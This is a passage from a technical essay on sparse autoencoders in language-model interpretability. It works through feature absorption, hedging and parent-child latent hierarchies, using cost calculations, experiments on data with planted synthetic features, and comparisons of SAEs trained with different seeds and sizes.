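bits, and Ayonrinde and colleagues add up this cost over the latents. Suppose that blue and square each occur in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they coincide in 1%. Two latents then cost 0.938 bits per input and three cost 0.954, so the extra latent isn't worth having. If they coincide in 5% of inputs, three latents cost only 0.859 bits and the composite pays for itself. The break-even point is at about 2.5%, a correlation of roughly 0.16. On this criterion a composite has to earn its place by occurring more often than chance would predict.

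### The running example in bits

In a hierarchy the "child only" latent disappears, leaving a choice between A and B. If the sender codes each latent separately, A takes H(0.25) + H(0.05), or about 1.098 bits per word, and B takes H(0.20) + H(0.05), or about 1.008, so B is again the better choice by this count.

But the separate code wastes bits. When A's parent latent is off, the child latent must be off too, yet the code still uses bits to send the child's state. A better code sends the parent's state first and the child's state only if the parent is on. This takes H(0.25) = 0.811 bits for the parent, plus H(0.2) = 0.722 bits for the child on a quarter of the words, for a total of about 0.992 bits per word. The same method works for B. When the composite latent is on, the parent latent must be off, so the code sends the parent's state only if the composite is off. This also takes about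 0.992 bits per word.

The two totals have to match because both dictionaries distinguish the same three cases (no initial S, an S-word other than "short", and "short" itself), and no code for those cases can average fewer bits.

| Cost per word | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents (L0) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sum of activations (L1), unit-length directions | 0.30 | 0.271 |
| On/off bits, latents coded separately | 1.098 | 1.008 |
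| On/off bits, code that uses the hierarchy | 0.992 | 0.992 |

All of these figures are calculated from an invented example, and the two rows of bits count only whether a latent is on, not its coefficient, which is how strongly it is active. Here every coefficient is 1, so there is nothing more to send. If the coefficients of p and c varied independently, the sender would need two numbers for "short" with either dictionary. If they rose and fell together, the sender would need one number with B and two with A, unless the sender used the fact that A's second number always matches its first. The figures also omit the dictionary itself, but both dictionaries have two directions, so describing either one takes the same number of bits at equal precision.

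Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a similar pair, "animal" and "bird", and reach a conclusion more favourable to A. They compare a conventional SAE that has separate latents for birds and for other animals with a hierarchical code that sends "bird" only after "animal", and they show that the hierarchical code is always shorter. That is correct, but only one of the two dictionaries gets the benefit of the better code. (They also give the hierarchical code's L0 as the frequency of animals plus the share of animals that are birds. The second term should be the share of all inputs that are birds, which in the running example gives 0.30 and not 0.45.)

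A might still be preferable because its code is easier to follow. Ayonrinde and colleagues want explanations to have *independent additivity*, which means a person can understand each part separately and then add the parts up. They argue that a tree of latents preserves this, since each child has a single path to its root and a person can understand the tree as a whole. That may be a good reason to choose A, but it rests on how easily people can read the code rather than on how many bits the code takes.

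B doesn't always have the shorter description, even under the separate code. Suppose the parent is present in 90% of inputs and the child in 45%. A takes H(0.90) + H(0.45), or about 1.46 bits. B needs about 1.99 bits because each of its latents is active on 45% of inputs, where entropy is close to its maximum. But B still has the lower L0, 0.90 against 1.35. So when the parent is very common, minimising L0 and minimising description length select different dictionaries.

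### When one parent latent replaces several children

With a high enough penalty, an SAE may use fewer latents by dropping the child concepts and coding only the parent. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. They call this parent-only coding "absorption", but that term usually refers to the opposite merger, in which the children's latents take over the parent.

The parent is a unit vector v, and each of its children is v + αrᵢ. The rᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to v and to each other, so α is the distance between a child and its parent. When k children are active at once, their vectors add, so the activation vector is kv plus the k differences αrᵢ. The loss for a code is its squared error plus λ for each active latent.

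A dictionary with one latent per child has no error and k active latents, so it costs λk. A dictionary with only the parent latent rebuilds kv and loses all the differences. Since they are perpendicular, the squared error is α²k, and the total cost is α²k + λ. Parent-only coding is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which for two or more active children means

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With two active children the threshold is 2α², and with four it is 4α²/3. For example, if α² = 0.25 and λ = 0.4, two active children give a loss of 0.8 with child coding and 0.9 with parent-only coding, so child coding is preferred. With four, the losses are 1.6 and 1.4, so the single parent latent is preferred. With only one active child, the losses are λ and α² + λ, so child coding has the lower loss at any penalty. "Short" is such a case, because a word can't be two different S-words at once. The theorem is more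 relevant to activations that mix several siblings, such as those a passage about apples and pears might produce.

The child latents in this comparison have the directions v + αrᵢ, so each one is a composite that includes the parent. The alternative to HiPACE's absorption is therefore a dictionary in which every child has absorbed its parent, by Chanin and colleagues' definition. Dictionary A, which has separate latents for the parent and the differences, is neither of the two options compared. Rebuilding the vector exactly with a dictionary like A takes k + 1 active latents, one more than with the composites.

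Zhang and colleagues also consider mixed codes, which activate the parent and some of the differences. A mixed code beats parent-only coding only if λ is below α², and beats child coding only if λ is above α² by some margin, so it is never the best option. This changes if the training method forces one latent to carry the parent direction. They suggest that Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small initial group of latents must reconstruct the activations on its own, could have this effect under an extra assumption. Activating a difference latent then adds a penalty of λ and removes α² of error. When λ is below α², the result is dictionary A, but only because the training method has already reserved a latent for the parent.

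To check the formula, Zhang and colleagues generated data for 30 combinations of family size and α². Each child was active with probability 0.3, and each combination had 20,000 samples. They computed the loss of both codes on every sample and recorded the penalty at which parent-only coding had the lower loss on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. The formula came within 15% of the recorded penalty in all 30 cases when applied to the most common number of active children, with a median error of 2.6%.

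That agreement is less impressive than "30 out of 30" sounds. The check evaluates the same two costs that the theorem compares, so what it tests is whether one typical value of k can stand in for the whole distribution. A tougher test used trained TopK SAEs, where the predicted crossover appeared within one step of the allowed number of active latents in 12 of 16 cases. The four misses all involved families of 16 children, for which the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences. A fixed limit on active latents is not the same as a price on each one, so these misses don't refute the theorem, but they do suggest caution in applying it to SAEs that people actually train. (Zhang and colleagues also look for the predicted pattern in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model.)

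### Cheap codes and the model's own computation

Levine asks whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that merely make its activations easier to describe. The sparsity and description-length results above give some reason to worry about the second possibility, because they depend on how often each concept appears in the SAE's training text. If someone trains a new SAE on a corpus where the parent is much more common, the dictionary with the shortest description can change from B to A, as it did in the 90% example, even though the language model is the same. Which dictionary has the shortest description therefore depends at least partly on the corpus.

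Preferring sparsity also means expecting features to be rare. Yet some latents in trained SAEs are *dense*, meaning active on a large share of inputs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a paper listed in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, that some of these latents are meaningful rather than training failures. If they are right, a low activation rate is a poor test of whether a feature is genuine. The test is especially likely to reject genuine parent features, since a parent is always at least as common as any of its children.

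A sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to represent a feature's absence instead of its presence. Suppose a feature with direction p is present in 90% of inputs. An SAE could give it a latent that is active 90% of the time. It could also add p to every reconstruction through the decoder's fixed offset and use a latent with direction −p to remove it from the other 10%. The reconstruction is the same, but L0 falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the second solution has a lower penalty. Description length doesn't separate the two, because H(0.9) and H(0.1) are equal. According to the Kempner Institute's *Science of AI* page, one of the institute's teams has made a broader criticism of SAEs, that their built-in assumptions bias them towards detecting only some of the concepts in a model's activations.

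Defenders of sparsity can reasonably reply that a model that relies on superposition must itself have a sparse code, because superposition depends on few concepts being active at once. A method that looks for sparse codes is therefore looking for the right kind of thing, and sparsity is more than a convenience for whoever writes the description. Ayonrinde and colleagues similarly suggest that SAEs compress activations so well because the true features are themselves sparse.

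Classical results cited by Levine also guarantee that the data determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. The guarantee still holds with some noise. Results of this kind lead Klindt and colleagues to recommend sparse coding for recovering features. But Levine points out that network activations break the conditions because their features co-occur. A hierarchy is an extreme case of co-occurrence. In dictionary A, the child latent is never active without the parent latent, whereas in B each latent is active by itself. Assuming that only one feature is active at a time therefore makes B the unique answer in the running example.

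That is probably the strongest argument from economy for the composite, but it assumes that the model's features are not nested, which is the point in dispute. The argument from superposition is too coarse to settle this. It gives a reason to expect dozens of active features out of many thousands, as in the GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000. Choosing A over B would raise that count from 65 to 66 on the word "short", and a model that can tolerate interference from 65 active features can presumably tolerate one more.

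## Experiments on data with planted features

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers can't check whether they are nested. With synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves by picking some directions and deciding how often each one is present. They add up the directions present in each input and train an SAE on the sums. They can then compare the SAE's decoder directions with the planted ones to see whether it found them.

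### Coloured shapes

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Anders and colleagues tested this on composition. Their data had four features in two pairs, and every input contained exactly one feature from each pair, just as a coloured shape has one colour and one shape. A tiny network compressed the four values into two dimensions, and they trained the SAEs on its activations. The network put the two features of each pair at opposite ends of an axis, and the two axes were perpendicular. By their standard, a correct SAE would have four latents pointing along the axes.

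In the first dataset, the two active features always had equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, which are sums of one feature from each pair. Only one of five SAEs with the same settings found any of the planted features. In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

Anders counted this as a failure. A commenter named Ali replied, "This, to me, seems like a success of the SAE." Ali argued that an SAE trains only on the activations, and that the same activations could have come from a different set of directions.

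Another commenter, Lawrence Chan, thought the problem was worse than that, because the diagonals described both datasets more naturally. When the two active features have equal strength A, every activation vector lies on a diagonal and has length √2A. One diagonal latent can reconstruct it with an activation of about 1.41A, whereas latents along the axes need a total of 2A. Anders agreed about the first dataset and conceded that its real features weren't the ones he had intended and claimed. He wished he had gone straight to the second dataset.

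Chan said much the same of the second dataset, whose main directions of variation he took to be the diagonals. A square has equal variance in every direction, so it has no main directions in that sense, but the L1 penalty still favours the diagonals. If the strengths are a and b, the activations of latents along the axes sum to a + b, which averages 1, while those of diagonal latents sum to √2 times the larger strength, which averages about 0.94.

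Anders agreed with Ali that a different set of directions could have produced the data. He had called the result a failure because he assumed that SAEs should recover the known underlying features. In this toy case, adding half of one diagonal to half of another recovers the planted features. He doubted that recovery would be this simple in a language model, and thought that learning the wrong directions would be a problem there.

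In a third version of the data, 75% of inputs contained only one feature, so the planted features usually appeared by themselves. If the tiny network stores them as before, latents along the axes have an expected L1 of about 0.63, against 0.77 for diagonal ones. More of the SAEs found the planted features, but not reliably, so some missed the intended solution even though it also had the lower expected L1. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, noticed something similar in the first dataset, where the SAEs often fell short of the exact diagonals that would have minimised their loss. Anders said this had surprised him too.

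### Four features, two of them nested

Chanin and colleagues planted a hierarchy in data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1. One feature is present in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three in 5%. They trained an SAE on 100 million of these inputs, using four latents and an L1 penalty.

When the four features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them in both its encoder and decoder. Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, allowing the second feature to occur only alongside the first, though still in 5% of inputs overall. The SAE again recovered the two unrelated features, but the other two latents formed dictionary B, including the negative component along c in the parent latent's encoder. Because the child was equally common in both runs, its rarity can't explain the difference.

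Chanin and colleagues also tried two versions of the data that dictionary B can't fit exactly. In one, the parent's strength varied. In the other, 5% of the child's occurrences lacked the parent.

| Data | Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying parent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Varying parent | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Varying parent | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
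| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child sometimes alone | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

In each of the first three rows, the child's latent is c + tp, as before, with t about 0.78, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing from the parent's direction. This is the soft absorption that varying strengths should produce.

The last two rows are more damaging to the SAE. Including a few inputs with the child alone lowered t to about 0.3, but not to zero. On those inputs the SAE still adds some of the parent feature, though it is absent, evidently because the lower activity on the common case outweighs the error on the rare one. In a similar run, quadrupling the L1 penalty stopped the parent latent from firing at all when both features were present.

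Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs and so fixes the average L0 directly. The test used 12 perpendicular features and set the average L0 to two. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of all inputs. That averages 2.14 active features per input, so dictionary A exceeds the limit, while dictionary B needs only 1.90 active latents. The run shows that absorption doesn't depend on L1, but it didn't test an SAE with room for both latents.

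A simple way to prevent absorption in data like these is to *tie* the weights, so that each latent uses the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. A tied SAE recovers the four planted features despite the nesting. It also recovers ten features in nine dimensions, though with some reconstruction error. In the running example, tying prevents absorption because a tied parent latent has the value p·p = 1 on "snake" and p·(p + c) = 1 on "short", so no threshold can turn it off for one word and leave it on for the other. Tying therefore makes dictionary B impossible to express, and the fact that a tied SAE learns A is not evidence that the data favour A.

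### Too few latents, or too few active ones

All of these SAEs had a latent for every planted feature. SAEs for language models probably have far fewer latents than there are features, if there is a definite number of features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the extreme case of an SAE with one latent and data with two perpendicular features.

With a parent in 25% of inputs and its child in 5%, the latent became a mixture in which c had about a quarter of the weight of p. This is close to the best that a single direction can do. A latent with unit direction u and no offset minimises the squared error by maximising the average of (u·x)², which here is

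0.20(u·p)² + 0.05(u·p + u·c)²

The maximum is at a direction proportional to p + 0.236c. So the reconstruction error causes this mixing, which Chanin and colleagues call *hedging*, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent hedging, because the child never appears without the parent, so adding some of c to the latent doesn't make the latent active more often.

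Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When the second feature could also occur alone but was more common alongside the first, the latent still mixed the two at an L1 coefficient of 0.001, but not at 0.1. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second regardless of the penalty. Adding a second latent eliminated hedging in both cases, whereas in the nested case it replaces hedging with absorption.

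In this example the average S-word is p + 0.2c, which is almost the same direction as the hedged latent, so hedging is hardly a mistake if we define a parent concept as the average of its members.

Chanin and colleagues also used the toy result to look for hedging in SAEs for real models. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Absorption should leave the parent's decoder direction unchanged, so they read this movement as hedging. In SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, the movement was largest when the SAE was narrow and was still present at 65,536 latents. Planted features were useful here because they suggested a specific pattern to check for in real models, where the true features are unknown.

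An SAE can have enough latents but too low a limit on how many are active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One of the five was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the feature that was correlated with them all. When the correlations were negative, these latents mixed in a negative amount of that feature.

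A larger version had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. The SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the planted features. At 18, some of the latents were wrong, and at 5, all of them were. The SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the planted features and held to the same L0. Choosing between these two by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the one with the correct features.

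In a hierarchy, though, the correct L0 depends on which features are taken to be the true ones. In the running example, it is 0.30 if the features are "starts with S" and "short", and 0.25 if they are "S-word other than 'short'" and "short". Setting L0 to 0.30 therefore assumes that dictionary A is the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the features. They reason that most latents in a good SAE should have decoder directions that barely overlap with any given activation vector. In the 50-feature data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0 of 11. Applied to a hierarchy, this test also tends to favour A. The composite latent in dictionary B is inactive on "snake", but its normalised direction has an overlap of 0.71 with "snake", compared with zero for the child latent in A. The test favours perpendicular directions, and p and c are perpendicular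 only because the example defines them that way.

### When an SAE finds neither answer

In a research agenda, Levine calls for a map of the conditions under which SAEs recover planted features or merge them. Plascencia measured part of this map using 256 features with overlapping random directions in 64 dimensions. The features form 128 pairs, and a chosen fraction of the pairs are nested. An ordinary feature has a strength between 1 and 2 when present and appears in 1 of every 32 inputs, so about eight features are active at once when no pairs are nested. The SAEs have a plain L1 penalty and 128, 256 or 512 latents.

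The full plan has 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and size, with 20 random starts for each. Plascencia ran ten combinations exactly as planned, training 200 SAEs. He then ran all 165 with a faster training method that uses small random batches, which added 3,300 SAEs. An SAE counted as a full recovery if each of the 256 features had its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merger if it was within a distance of 0.05 of a weighted sum of two features and had a cosine of no more than 0.90 with either feature.

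None of the 3,500 SAEs achieved a full recovery, and none contained a merger. (The 1,100 companion SAEs with only 128 latents could not have recovered 256 features.) Reconstruction was still nearly perfect in the 200 specified runs. The loss, which is half the squared error, averaged at most 0.0056 for any combination, while half the squared length of the vectors averages roughly 5 to 9.

These SAEs had not recognisably recovered the planted dictionary. For a typical feature, the most similar latent had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Random directions would give about a third, so training had moved the latents towards the features but not close to them. The codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the planted ones. With 256 latents, no nesting and the strongest penalty, about 123 latents were active on an average input that contained eight features. Plascencia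 calls this combination of accurate reconstruction, poor alignment and dense codes a *diffuse phase*.

Doubling the number of updates at the best penalty barely changed the median cosine, which went from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small batches reached about the same level 64 times faster. Adding latents helped a little. At one setting, going from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%, and the highest share in any of the companion runs was 4.6%.

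Nesting, which the map was meant to explore, had little effect. At the strongest penalty, the median cosine was 0.58 with no nested pairs and 0.47 when every pair was nested. That decline is hard to interpret because the design also makes nested children rarer. A nested child is present only if its own random draw and its parent's both succeed, which happens in 1 of 1,024 inputs instead of 1 of 32. In a training set of 262,144 inputs, a nested child appears about 256 times and an ordinary feature about 8,192 times. Plascencia acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects and plans runs with matched frequencies. The four-feature experiment didn't have this problem because the child's frequency stayed at 5% throughout.

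Other parts of the design also make mergers less likely. The L1 saving from absorption is proportional to the child's frequency, so merging saves very little when the child appears in only 1 of 1,024 inputs. Parent and child strengths also vary independently, and a parent can be half as strong as its child, so t can be at most 0.5 if reconstruction is to be exact. For perpendicular features, a latent with t = 0.5 has a cosine of 0.894 with the child and barely qualifies as a merger. Softer absorption, with t below about 0.48, would not qualify. But alignment was about as poor in data without nested pairs, so overlooked mergers can't be the main explanation.

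It is less clear why these SAEs did so much worse than the ones in toy experiments. Superposition is one possible explanation, since the four features planted in those experiments were perpendicular and these 256 overlap, but superposition doesn't always prevent recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on 3,200 independent features planted in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8.

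By the compressed-sensing rule that Klindt and colleagues use, K log(N/K), those data need about 102 dimensions and have 100, while Plascencia's need about 28 and have 64. The rule holds only up to a constant factor, but it suggests that Plascencia's features should have been easier to recover. The L1 penalty and SAE training may therefore explain the difference in results more than the data do. A TopK SAE limited to eight latents per input can't use 123. The two experiments also differ in other ways, and Plascencia lists testing other types of SAE as future work.

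Korznikov and colleagues also made some features much more common than others, as seems to be the case in practice. The TopK SAE's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of it among the most common features. These data had no hierarchy, so rarity alone can make an SAE miss a feature. The confound in Plascencia's design is therefore a real concern.

A diffuse SAE doesn't support either side of the dispute, since it contains neither c nor p + c. SAEs for language models don't look diffuse in the share of latents that are active. The GPT-2 SAE described earlier had well under 1% active, not close to half. But the result means good reconstruction is not reassuring on its own, because an SAE can reconstruct the data almost perfectly and still find almost none of the planted features.

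### The circularity objection

When an SAE returns p + c from data in which someone planted p and c, its answer is wrong only because that person chose p and c as the features. Researchers disagree about whether a language model builds "short" in the same way, so anyone who calls p and c the true features of a real model because they were the true features of a simulation is assuming the answer. Ali makes the same objection in the comment about the coloured shapes, a setting without a hierarchy.

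The scores that researchers use on synthetic data make this easy to see. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two of them. One pairs each latent with a planted direction and averages the cosines. The other pairs each latent with the planted feature whose activity it tracks best, and calculates an F1 score. Applied to the running example, with the earlier frequencies of 20% for other S-words and 5% for "short", they give these results:

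| Planted features | A, directions | A, activity | B, directions | B, activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c, with c only alongside p | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| p and p + c, never together | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The activations are identical in both rows, so no method that works from activations alone can get a perfect score on both. A tied SAE gets one on the first row, and an SAE that absorbs gets one on the second. Which SAE counts as having failed depends on which features the experimenter intended as the true ones.

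In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the standard defence of testing SAEs on planted features, which is that an SAE that fails on data whose features are directions by construction has little hope on a language model, where they may not be. They describe their benchmark as a lower bound, so passing it would prove little about real models. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features belong to 128 trees of parents and children. None of the five types of SAE they tested achieved a perfect score.

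That defence seems right for most of the failures in this section. No one thinks an SAE should spread eight features over 123 latents, or mix "French poetry" with a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. The defence works less well for absorption, where the supposed failure correctly answers a different question about the same data.

The two rows of the table are arguably not equally plausible. Random directions in 768 dimensions have cosines of about 0.04, while p and p + c have a cosine of 0.71. So much overlap would be a strange coincidence if a model had stored "short" as a unit of its own, unrelated to other S-words. This is a good reason not to treat the two as unrelated, but the component they share needn't be a separate unit, as with blue squares and blue circles.

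The experiments that best avoid the objection use data that count against the composite. When the child sometimes occurred without its parent, dictionary B could no longer fit every input, and Chanin and colleagues still found partial absorption. When most of the coloured-shape inputs contained a single feature, the planted directions also incurred the lower penalty, and some of the SAEs still missed them. Both results are errors on either view of what a feature is. Varying the strengths of parent and child independently could provide a similar test on a larger scale, provided that parents are sometimes much weaker than their children. SynthSAEBench instead makes a child's strength vary with its parent's. That may well be realistic, but it removes some of the variation that could be used to distinguish A from B.

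Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that their benchmark reproduces several patterns found in SAEs for language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents on it despite poor reconstruction. This is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations. It would be better evidence about hierarchies if those patterns disappeared when the same benchmark was built with composites as the planted features.

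## Comparing dictionaries trained on language models

Real models have no planted dictionary to check against, but researchers can compare trained dictionaries with each other. If a model has one true set of features, SAEs trained on it should presumably learn similar latents whatever their size or initialization. Agreement would be weak evidence for such a set, because SAEs trained with the same penalty may share the same bias towards dictionary B. Disagreement is more informative, because two different dictionaries can't both be the complete list of the model's features.

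### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Both used the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

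Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, activated on characters inside longer words.

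The result depends on how the SAEs are trained. Overlap rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Leask and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty on GPT-2 Small, found that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size. (Their test was also easier to pass, because it looked only at decoder directions and didn't require one-to-one pairs.)

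This disagreement probably has little to do with parent and child concepts. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, whereas both changes made SAEs trained with different seeds agree more. They also found no absorption in their SAEs, though they warn that the usual metric may not detect it in the part of the network they studied.

Dictionary A would also be hard to distinguish from dictionary B with their test. The two parent latents have the same decoder direction, and their encoder weights, p and p − c, have a cosine of 0.707. The child latent in A and the composite in B have the same encoder weights, and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.707. Both pairs just pass the 0.7 threshold, so two SAEs could differ completely in absorption and still count as having learned the same latents. If the child's part of the vector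 were weaker than the parent's, the child and composite would fail the test.

Later work helps clarify what the unmatched latents are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart under a new seed. Stable latents carried most of what mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model, the SAEs recovered the subspace occupied by a group of planted features, but divided it into different latents depending on the seed.

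Dictionaries A and B are two such divisions of one plane. A latent for the single word "short" also seems closer to a rare surface pattern than a latent for all S-words does, so child latents in a spelling hierarchy may be less reproducible than their parents. Even if they are, we couldn't infer from that whether the child's direction should include p.

### When two latents count as the same

The comparisons so far assume a test for whether two latents match, and the choice of test matters a lot in a hierarchy. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three such tests in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* Decoder similarity is the cosine between two latents' decoder directions. Activation similarity is the average product of their activations, scaled to equal 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. Causal similarity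 compares how removing each latent's contribution changes the model's output.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can give opposite results, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. Suppose one latent is active for weak values of some property and another is active for strong values. They have the same decoder direction but are never active together, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.

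With the earlier frequencies (20% other S-words and 5% "short"), the running example gives these values:

| Pair of latents | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Parent in A, parent in B | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Child in A, composite in B | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Parent in A, composite in B | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Comparing directions suggests that A and B have the same parent and different children, while comparing activity suggests that they have the same child and slightly different parents. Causal similarity can't be calculated from the activations, because it depends on the rest of the model. If the later layers don't use p, removing c has the same effect as removing p + c, so the child and the composite are causally the same latent. If the later layers do use p, the child and the composite may be causally different.

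Suvorikova and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. They assign each latent an *energy*, its average squared activation when decoder directions have unit length. They then move the energy of one dictionary onto the latents of the other, with a larger penalty for moving energy between dissimilar latents, and choose the plan with the lowest total penalty. In the running example, A's parent has energy 0.25 and its child 0.05, while B's parent has 0.20 and its composite 0.10. The best plan moves 80% of the energy of A's parent to B's parent, and the other 20% to the composite along with all the energy of A's child. That 20% is the share of the parent's energy that B has absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for a family of cases like this one, but the result is this easy to interpret only when the four latents are considered alone, because in a full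 dictionary the same energy could go to any of thousands of latents.

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to SAEs with 64 latents each, trained on a very small language model of children's stories. Two latents from different seeds both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. One would expect this pattern if the first latent were a narrower version of the second. They caution, though, that such fractions don't show that two latents mean the same thing or affect the model in the same way.

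In three larger models, including GPT-2 Small, the strongest latents held half of the energy and accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement between seeds. The weakest held a tenth of the energy but accounted for 28–40%. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the latents most important for reconstruction are also the most reproducible.

### Moving latents between SAEs of different sizes

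A larger SAE could contain everything in a smaller one plus extra latents, or it could describe the same information at a finer level. To find out which, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They also used two publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Leask and colleagues' method, *stitching*, starts by adding a single latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the latent largely duplicates something already there. The cosine between the new latent's decoder direction and the closest one in the smaller SAE predicts the outcome fairly well. For GPT-2, latents with a cosine below 0.7, which they called *novel latents*, tended to reduce the error, while those above 0.7, which they called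 *reconstruction latents*, tended to increase it. For Gemma they set the threshold at 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest directions in the smallest SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smallest SAE's, so novel latents explain roughly half of the improvement.

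Reconstruction latents need a different treatment, because they overlap with latents that are already there. Leask and colleagues connected every pair of latents with a cosine above the threshold and exchanged each connected group as a whole. For example, one latent from the smaller SAE might make way for two narrower ones from the larger SAE. By adding the novel latents and then exchanging the groups, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. The exchanges usually lowered L0, because the larger SAE describes similar information with fewer active latents. (The paper is inconsistent about the error. The main text reports that exchanges lower it on average, while an appendix reports that they generally raise it.)

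The distinction between novel and reconstruction latents is less clear in a hierarchy than the names suggest. Suppose the small SAE has only the latent p, so that on "short" it misses c and has a squared error of 1. If the larger SAE is dictionary A, its child latent c has a cosine of 0 with p, so it counts as novel, and adding it removes the error. If the larger SAE is dictionary B, its composite has a cosine of 0.707 with p and counts as a reconstruction latent. Adding it gives 2p + c, which again has an error of 1, so the composite seems to contribute nothing. But replacing p with both latents of dictionary B removes the error. The same new information about "short" is therefore novel in dictionary A but a finer version of an existing latent in dictionary B.

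This doesn't threaten the main conclusion that small SAEs are incomplete. If anything, counting only the novel latents understates how much they miss. The error was also still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so these SAEs hadn't reached a size where nothing was left to add.

### Taking decoder directions apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs were similar to several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE instead of on a model's activations. It rebuilds each direction as a sparse sum of *meta-latents*. They applied it to the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using 2,304 meta-latents, and an average of four were active per direction.

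The best-known result is the latent for Albert Einstein, whose direction breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby includes meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. The first-letter meta-latents match the running example surprisingly well. They suggest that a latent for one word can contain the direction for its first letter, as p + c does, but they don't show whether a separate first-letter latent was inactive on that word.

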